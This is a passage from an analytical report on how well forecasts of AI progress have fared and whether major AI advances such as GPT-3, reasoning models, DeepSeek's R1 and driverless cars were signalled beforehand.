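While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was already too low for the end of 2024. About two-thirds of the people on the final leaderboard answered afterwards and could start from the new score. A forecast of no change from o3's scores would still have missed by an average of 30 points.

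The forecasters overestimated scores only on SWE-bench Verified, and faulty tasks may be part of the reason. Epoch AI doubted this in its post because estimates at the time put the error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI's later audit found faulty tests in at least 16% of the problems. If all of those tests had rejected every correct answer, a model that didn't cheat could have scored at most 84%, below the median forecast.

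The same people did much worse on effects outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", and it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. These mistakes matter because governments have to prepare for effects on people more than for benchmark scores.

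### What the current panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to question the same people repeatedly. The panel has more than 330 AI scientists, industry specialists, economists and policy researchers, and 60 superforecasters, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the experts' errors, since they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

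Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the whole year and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

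Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days to the end of December requires 1.18 doublings, or one every 216 days. This nearly matches METR's 2025 rate for the 50% horizon, about one doubling every seven months. At the faster rate of recent years, about one every four months, the forecast would have been 6.4 hours. Panellists may have reached their figures without extrapolating a doubling rate, but the median expert expected much slower growth than the latest measurements suggested.

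Panellists who treated the starting figure of 1.5 hours as the current frontier may also have started too low, because METR's chart lags behind releases. The best model in existence on 20 April may already have been well ahead of the best one on the chart.

The panel's longer-range forecasts also look too slow. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from Mythos Preview's level, it would reach eight hours in February 2027. Growth could slow, but it would have to slow a great deal for the experts' 2030 date to be right.

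An earlier survey in late 2025 asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later models might score lower on a new set, but FRI will count 33% as the minimum result for its question.

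This result is weaker evidence than it seems for five years of progress in a few weeks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14% corresponds to about two, so the result beat the forecast by three problems. Earlier models had also solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

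### When the forecast is too fast

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then speeds up dramatically. Its authors have since estimated that real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Twelve months of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months at the first rate and 16 at the second.

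Much of the shortfall concerned how much AI was speeding up the work of AI researchers. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains that the forecasters had lowered their estimate of this effect for early 2025, so their new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their original one for the start of the scenario. They had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers, which is an easy mistake when the only good data are inside companies.

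Compute mostly grew on the scenario's schedule, with the possible exception of the size of the largest training run. The authors' best guess was that no company had carried out a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were very unsure because companies keep these figures private, which can make even a prediction about something as concrete as a training run hard to grade.

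The authors also graded themselves, and any single percentage depends on which predictions they include and how they weight them. The AI Futures Project staff's results in the AI Digest survey are a partial check on their judgement. The check is not independent, because Lifland, who works for the project, chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They were among the better forecasters of 2025, but their weakest answers, on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, were too high.

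An official who had planned around *AI 2027* would have been ready several months early. That could be expensive if it meant restricting products or retraining workers for changes that had not yet happened. The grading also covers only the early part of the scenario, while its most important claim, that automated research will cause a sudden acceleration, concerns later years.

### Scoring old scan lists

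Most horizon scans produce a list of topics without probabilities, so grading one means deciding afterwards which topics became important. Conservation scientists provide the best example. In 2009 they chose 15 little-known issues that might greatly affect the world's biological diversity. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, looked at how each had developed in scientific papers and the news:

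| Effect after ten years | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| Widespread | 5 |
| Moderate | 6 |
| Low | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five include microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to study the environment. The list's precision was 33% if only widespread effects count as a success, and 73% if moderate effects count too. That range makes it hard to say whether the scan met any standard, and the scanners had not set one in 2009.

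Nobody can calculate the scan's recall from this review, because it covers only the issues on the list. If ten other issues of similar importance had surprised conservationists, the strict Critical Success Index would be 5 / (5 + 10 + 10), or 20%. *Ten Years On* also reports that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the issues and more involved in them since 2009. The scan may have contributed to this attention, which may in turn have led to some of the papers and news stories that counted in the scan's favour.

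In AI, the closest equivalent is the list of about ten predictions that ends each yearly State of AI Report. Each prediction is written so that it can be checked a year later, and its wording never changes afterwards. In its published record, the State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, a precision of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits.

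The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and the grading can make a large difference to the score. It counted two of its ten predictions from 2025 as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. The success rate is therefore 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. For example, the report predicted that opposition to data centres would affect the 2026 American elections. The opposition became a campaign issue, but the report gave only partial credit because the prediction also required an effect on the results. The report publishes a reason for every grade, so readers can challenge its decisions.

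The predictions were more accurate on industry and research than on investment and geopolitics. In an analysis of those made up to 2024, with half credit allowed, they scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. Some subjects had as few as four predictions, so only the broad pattern deserves much weight.

Many of the predictions that missed their dates came true later. The State of AI Report 2018 predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That did not happen in time, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. An official who had used the warning to study chip supply would have had about three extra years to do so. A scan list should therefore grade separately whether a development happened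 and whether it happened when predicted.

These predictions still do not show how much of AI's progress the report anticipated, because its authors have not listed the important developments they failed to predict. They also deliberately chose unusual events, so a hit rate of 48% may be impressive. Judging that would require other people's estimates, made at the same time, of how likely each event was.

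### Experts, superforecasters or simple rules?

Across all 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, experts on their own subjects and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where everyone expected too much. Experts predicted that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but it removed 0.01 million.

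Experts may have expected more technical progress in general, which would explain both results because it would have helped them where progress was fast and hurt them where it was slow. If so, their better scores on AI are only weak evidence that they can tell fast fields from slow ones.

Individual participants in the tournament could not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

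The questions were easy for the simple rules because many concerned rare disasters that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The result is weak evidence about AI benchmarks, where assuming no change fails badly, as it did in 2025. Trend extrapolation can also fail when a benchmark is new and has almost no history, or when growth speeds up.

A programme with little money can sensibly start from the recent trend and adjust it if there is a specific reason. The median of a varied group will usually be safer than one expert's opinion, but it may still be wrong if most members start from the same outdated figure, as they may have done with METR's time horizon. Organisers could reduce this risk by giving everyone the latest results before they answer, including any not yet on the official chart.

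Accuracy about next year's benchmark scores has so far been a poor guide to whose long-term view to trust, so a programme cannot simply follow whoever did best last time. FRI found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

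### Why so few questions have answers

Most of the tournament's questions concern 2030 or later, and surveys about human-level AI look even further ahead. According to Sarma and colleagues, the largest recent survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had found one year before. Nobody can yet score either forecast, but a shift of that size shows that the previous survey's date was a poor basis for planning.

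Some questions have no objective test. One LEAP question is whether most of its panellists will one day agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the 2022 tournament left the philosopher Nick Bostrom to decide a similar question. Such questions are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030, then presented the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

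Even a precise question can be hard to resolve if the measure it depends on is removed or becomes unreliable. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. LEAP's question about an eight-hour horizon at 80% success could be hard to resolve because a model that reached it would probably have a 50% horizon well above 16 hours, where METR's task set at the time of the survey was unreliable.

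Early results can also make forecasters seem too cautious, even if they are not. When a question asks in which year something will happen, organisers can score it early only if the event happens early. They could score the Olympiad question in 2025 because AI reached the gold standard that year. A milestone that people expected in 2028 but that arrives in 2035 will not appear in the record for another nine years. Questions about a score on a fixed date, such as those on MATH and MMLU, avoid this problem.

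The same improvement in language models raised all four AI results in the 2022 tournament, so a forecaster who underestimated it would have been wrong about all of them. Because the results were not independent, multiplying the probabilities that forecasters gave each one overstates how badly they did. That calculation gives a joint probability of 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts. The tournament is good evidence that forecasters missed one very large development, but much weaker evidence that they will always be too slow, and the benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly close.

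## Which advances were signalled beforehand, and which were missed?

Forecasting contests cover only the questions their organisers think to ask. In 2021, for example, no contest offered a prize for predicting that a Chinese hedge fund would build one of the world's best AI models. To find out whether people could have foreseen such a development, one has to start from the event and look for earlier documents that pointed to it.

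A warning can fail at four points. There may have been no public signal (absent), or the people who needed the signal may never have seen it (unread). They may have seen it and thought it wrong or unimportant (disbelieved), or accepted it and done nothing (unused). The remedy depends on which of these happened. For example, reading more papers does not help an office that had already read the right one and dismissed it.

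Old signals look clearer in hindsight because we already know which papers to read. The best protection against this bias is to look at other signals from the same period that seemed equally promising.

### GPT-3 and the scaling papers

In December 2017, researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu published a strong early signal that size would matter. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used about 50 years of processor time to train models of many sizes for translation, speech recognition, image recognition and language modelling (predicting the next word or character). In all four, once there was enough data to learn from, error fell by a steady percentage with each tenfold increase in training data. Better model designs lowered the error but did not make it fall faster as data grew.

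The result for language looked discouraging. The error of models that predict words was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.066. Ten times as much data therefore reduced the error by only 14%, and halving the error would take almost 40,000 times as much data. The exponents were −0.13 for translation and about −0.3 for speech and images. The comparison is rough because the fields measure error differently, but a ranking of the four by speed of improvement would have put language last. Nothing in the curves suggested that a model with a lower error would be able to follow instructions or write code.

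In January 2020, OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gave formulas for how error falls with a model's size, data and compute. Its acknowledgements include Jack Clark, who later co-wrote an argument for government monitoring of AI, and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, so at least a few people interested in early warning knew of the paper.

OpenAI posted its GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The Baidu paper gave a lead time of 30 months, and OpenAI's earlier paper gave four.

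Few people thought GPT-3 important even after it was announced. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the announcement seemed to have "sunk almost without a trace", and two years later recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the consensus had been "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Critics saw a very expensive model with moderately better benchmark scores. Gwern argued that the benchmarks did not measure most of what was new, and that people had to use the model to appreciate it.

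OpenAI had trusted its own scaling curves. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) explains that scaling laws "de-risk investments" because a developer can estimate a large model's general performance before paying to train it. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, which was a lot for a research project but trivial for a government.

Gwern also doubted that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that later founded DeepSeek, changed its approach within a year. Liang Wenfeng, who ran the fund, told the journalist Lily Yu (于丽丽, 2023) in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that GPT-3 had made it clear that AI would need a lot of compute. In 2021 High-Flyer invested a billion yuan in a computer with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and Liang recalled that most people could not understand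 why.

The American government began to act on compute in the same year. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, the former White House adviser dates the work on chip export controls to a small group that arrived in 2021. The controls followed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. They are weaker evidence that anyone had heeded the scaling papers, because their official justification also covered nuclear weapons and code-breaking.

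Sceptics in 2020 had reasonable grounds for doubt. Gwern had expected a smaller model, and thought that results from six other large projects, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, suggested the gains were starting to shrink. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a LessWrong essay, accepts that the new language models were a huge advance but argues that most of the advance came with the smallest of them, and that increasing their size mainly made existing abilities more reliable. Other popular lines of research were also competing for attention, and language models were not among the ten computing topics that Klavans and colleagues ranked highest for growth in 2018.

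### Reasoning models and the papers on checking steps

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Researchers had been publishing parts of the idea since 2021, when some began training "verifiers", models that judge whether another model's solution to a mathematics problem is correct. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) lists five such papers from 2021 to 2023.

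A model can try the same problem many times. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct solution in 500 attempts is over 99%. A verifier is trained to recognise which solution is correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published by OpenAI researchers in May 2023, compared two ways to train one. The first used only the final answer, which can be right by luck if two mistakes cancel out. The second used a judgement on every step. When each verifier picked the best of 500 solutions, the one trained on steps did significantly better. The experiment showed publicly that a model could do better by spending far more computation on each answer.

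DeepSeek published another part of the method in February 2024, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A model writes a group of solutions to each question, a second model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each solution's credit is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four solutions score 1 and two score 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the solutions that scored 1 get +1 and the others get −1. The team tried scoring both whole solutions and individual steps. In June, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) proposed a way to label the steps automatically.

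The first verifiers appeared about three years beforehand, OpenAI's paper on steps 16 months, *DeepSeekMath* seven months and the June paper three months. Specialists clearly read this work, since they kept building on it. But every paper was about mathematics, so readers had to guess that the approach would help with other subjects. They also had to guess that a company would soon sell it.

The papers may also have drawn attention to the wrong part of the method. According to a later review, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the central difficulty with step-checking is getting reliable labels without paying people to mark every step. Some newer methods derive step scores from final answers instead. OpenAI has not fully published how it built o1, so outsiders can't tell how much it relied on checking steps. In 2023, an analyst could have correctly predicted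 that models would soon improve through practice and longer reasoning, but might have been wrong to expect a large industry of step-marking.

Some officials did get a warning. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said her team had spoken to senior officials before the release, including National Security Council members and Department of Energy representatives. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the company told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months after o1, so the estimate was close. Mulligan said DeepSeek nevertheless stunned people in government and industry. It is unclear what the officials did with the information.

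### DeepSeek before January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 18%, cutting its market value by $589 billion (Mok, *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*). Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, described both investors and the new administration as surprised. The White House press secretary said the president saw the news as a "wake-up call" and that the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications (Axios, *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI*, 2025).

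The clearest early signal was Yu's interview with Liang, which appeared in Chinese on 23 May 2023, 20 months before R1. Liang said that DeepSeek would pursue artificial general intelligence and share most of its results. Yu's article also cited a report that High-Flyer was one of at most five companies in China with over 10,000 high-performance chips.

The next strong signal was the DeepSeek-V2 model, released on 6 May 2024. It had 21 billion active parameters and trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, so the formula for training compute gives

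6 × 21 billion × 8.1 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The next day, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, estimated that this was a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, for a model whose performance was not far behind. They concluded that "Chinese companies are now competitive as well". Six days later, Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 372*, an issue of his newsletter, that DeepSeek's team deeply understood how to train ambitious models, and that "Made in China will be a thing for AI models". These warnings came more than eight months before R1 was released.

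DeepSeek charged one yuan per million tokens to run V2, about a seventieth of the cost of GPT-4 Turbo. Within days, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices, according to an interview translated in *Deepseek*, an article in the American newsletter ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" and reported that an early version of R1 had beaten o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) discussed the article on 31 December, 20 days before R1 came out.

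Accounts differ on what Washington knew about DeepSeek. *How DC Missed DeepSeek*, published in From the New World, says its writer never heard anyone in the capital mention the company in 2024, and suggests that common knowledge in industry takes around two years to get there. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, cites reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. Both accounts can be true, because staff may have tried the product without anyone warning senior officials what it meant. The intelligence agencies' work is mostly secret, so they may also have given a warning that officials did not act on.

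Some people had the information but expected a different outcome. In October 2023, a ChinaTalk guest said that China would lag for a while, partly because he had heard that its rules for AI models were much stricter. He later examined that mistake in a comment on ChinaTalk.

R1 was also less of a technical surprise than the market's reaction suggests. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* points out that people were impressed when DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, released that May. Matching an older model with less compute is normal in AI. S&P Global describes the market's response to V3 as delayed, since investors grasped its importance only after R1 and DeepSeek's phone app became popular. A programme that tracked capabilities could have expected a model like V3 without foreseeing a fall in Nvidia's shares.

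### How many other companies looked like DeepSeek?

Some signs that people now cite would have been nearly useless at the time. The Cipher Brief mentions DeepSeek's large office in a Beijing technology district and the computing subsidies in its home city, Hangzhou, but many Chinese technology companies have large offices or receive subsidies.

The chip count was much more selective. An analyst who had flagged all five companies with over 10,000 chips would have been right about DeepSeek and perhaps wrong about the other four, a precision of at least 20%. Watching Chinese AI start-ups would have meant following seven companies, several of which Liang expected to disappear or change course. One person could follow both lists.

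Patel and Nishball, who noticed DeepSeek, also reported a rumour that Google's Gemini 2 Ultra surpassed GPT-4 Turbo in every way, and that Microsoft wanted its own GPT-4-class model, MAI-1, by the end of May 2024. Google never released a model called Gemini 2 Ultra, and Microsoft did not offer the public a MAI-1 model until August 2025. But they also expected Meta's largest Llama 3 model to match GPT-4, and it roughly did when it came out in July 2024.

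Clark's issue covered three other research results. One team had trained AI doctors in a simulated hospital, another had taught small robots to play football using their own cameras, and a third had published a way to get around models' safety rules, which Clark tried without success. None led to anything like the events of January 2025. A reader who treated all four results, including DeepSeek's, as warnings would have been right about one, a precision of 25%. This issue is also a favourable choice because it contains the DeepSeek story.

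### Driverless cars

Around 2016, nearly every large car maker and technology company predicted that automated driving would be widespread by 2020, according to Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*. Tesla's Elon Musk called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" in 2016. General Motors promised mass-produced cars without steering wheels by 2019, and Ford promised them by 2021, according to AEI's *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*. Business Insider forecast 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, some of them only partly autonomous.

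Test figures seemed to support the promises. California made companies report each year how far their test cars had driven and how often a person had to take over. But even if a car needed help only once every 5,000 miles, a taxi driving 50,000 miles a year would need it ten times, and a fleet of 1,000 would need it about 27 times a day. With nobody in the driving seat, any of these incidents could cause a crash.

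Mileage is also of little use for judging how difficult the driving was. In April 2025 Tesla reported 50,000 miles of driverless travel, all by new cars going from the production line to a parking area at its factories. CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* (2025) contrasts this with nearly 100 million driverless miles at Waymo, Google's sister company.

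Scholastic reports that Waymo opened the first fully driverless taxi service in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. The promises made in 2016 gave about four years' notice and came true on time if the forecast event was a company carrying passengers without a driver, but they were a false alarm if it was widespread use by 2020. Most planners needed to know about widespread use, because one suburban taxi service does not put many drivers out of work or change how a country builds roads.

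Companies believed the signal and acted on it. The Week's *Tech leaders promised we'd be riding in driverless vehicles by now* reports that General Motors and others had spent an estimated $100 billion by the time Apple abandoned its own decade-long car project. Unlike High-Flyer's spending on chips, these much larger sums were not a useful signal. Heavy investment shows that a company is serious, but the company can still misjudge how hard the problem is.

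There were cautious forecasts too. Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* credits Honda with a more reasonable one. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 American cities before 2028, one of the dated predictions he has graded every year since. In his latest grading, he notes that Waymo doubled in 2026 but would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong, which he does not expect.

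Language models spread faster than self-driving cars partly because their mistakes usually do less harm. GPT-3 could be useful even if half of its drafts were bad, because a person could discard them. A car has to handle almost every situation correctly before it can operate without a driver. A scanner who sees an impressive demonstration should therefore ask how reliable the system must be before people can use it.

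### Where each warning failed

| Case | Strong early signal | Advance | Lead time | Who acted beforehand | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language ability from scale | Baidu paper, December 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 30 months | OpenAI | Disbelieved |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI paper on steps, May 2023 | o1, September 2024 | 16 months | OpenAI | Unread outside the field; scale of the result absent |
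| DeepSeek | Interview, May 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 20 months | Chinese competitors, from May 2024 | Unread by senior officials |
| Driverless cars | Company promises, about 2016 | One taxi service, October 2020 | About four years; none for widespread use | Car and technology companies | Believed too readily |

Whether an advance counts as signalled or missed depends on whose view one takes. In May 2024, readers of two specialist newsletters knew about DeepSeek's progress, and it gave ByteDance a reason to cut prices, but most of Washington was apparently unaware of it. None of the four cases is clearly a signal that people received but didn't act on. The closest is OpenAI's briefing, after which officials knew that competitors might be only months behind but were still unprepared for one of them to catch up.

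A programme that counted publications would probably have missed GPT-3, because only a handful of papers contained the evidence. A few technical staff who read those papers and then tried the model would have had little advance warning of GPT-3 itself, but they could have told ministers in mid-2020 what such models could do, more than two years before ChatGPT. Staff who relied on benchmark scores might have agreed with the critics.

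Public papers showed the direction of progress on reasoning models, but not when the improvement would come or how large it would be. OpenAI had that information, so a programme could have supplied it only with inside access, through embedded evaluators or the training reports that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed.

DeepSeek would have been the easiest to spot. One analyst who read Chinese and followed chip purchases could have put it on a shortlist in 2023 and moved it to the top in May 2024. Hannas and Chang wanted an American centre to do this kind of open-source intelligence work. The names on DeepSeek's papers were another public source. The Hoover Institution later traced the careers of the researchers behind five of the papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. The analyst would also have needed a way to reach senior officials. The Cipher Brief recommends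 regular assessments of emerging technologies for Congress and the public, and fewer restrictions on contact between intelligence analysts and American companies.

Forecasts about driverless cars were overconfident, and more scanning would probably have made them more so. Clear definitions, a record of past promises and independent tests on ordinary roads could have helped. Brooks did much of this alone by defining his terms and dating his predictions.

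### What four chosen cases cannot prove

These cases can't show how often early warning works, because they were chosen after their outcomes were known. Suppose 200 signals as strong as the Baidu paper appeared between 2017 and 2024, and three of them led to an important advance. Precision would be only 1.5%, yet someone writing a history of those three advances would find a good signal before each one. Clark's newsletter and the list of Chinese chip owners provide only small, uneven samples of the signals that did not lead to important advances.

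The lead times depend on where one starts counting. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Banko and Brill in which errors on a language task already seemed to follow a power law as the data grew. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) goes back to a 1993 paper, which would give GPT-3 a lead time of 27 years. No government could have used a warning that early. The dates in the table mark when a well-informed reader might reasonably have started to pay attention, and another author could move each by a year or more.

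The cases are also connected, so they provide less evidence than three independent successes would. Liang built his computer partly because of GPT-3, and DeepSeek trained R1 with a method from *DeepSeekMath*, one of the signals for o1.

Finally, a search through old documents can find only advances that left documents. If a company kept a new ability secret until release, there would be little to reconstruct, and few historians would choose the case. All four cases had some earlier signal, but that reflects how they were found. The jump in hacking ability in spring 2026 may be closer to an advance with no signal, since the models exceeded both of AISI's published trends and most of the evidence about them was inside the companies until shortly before release.
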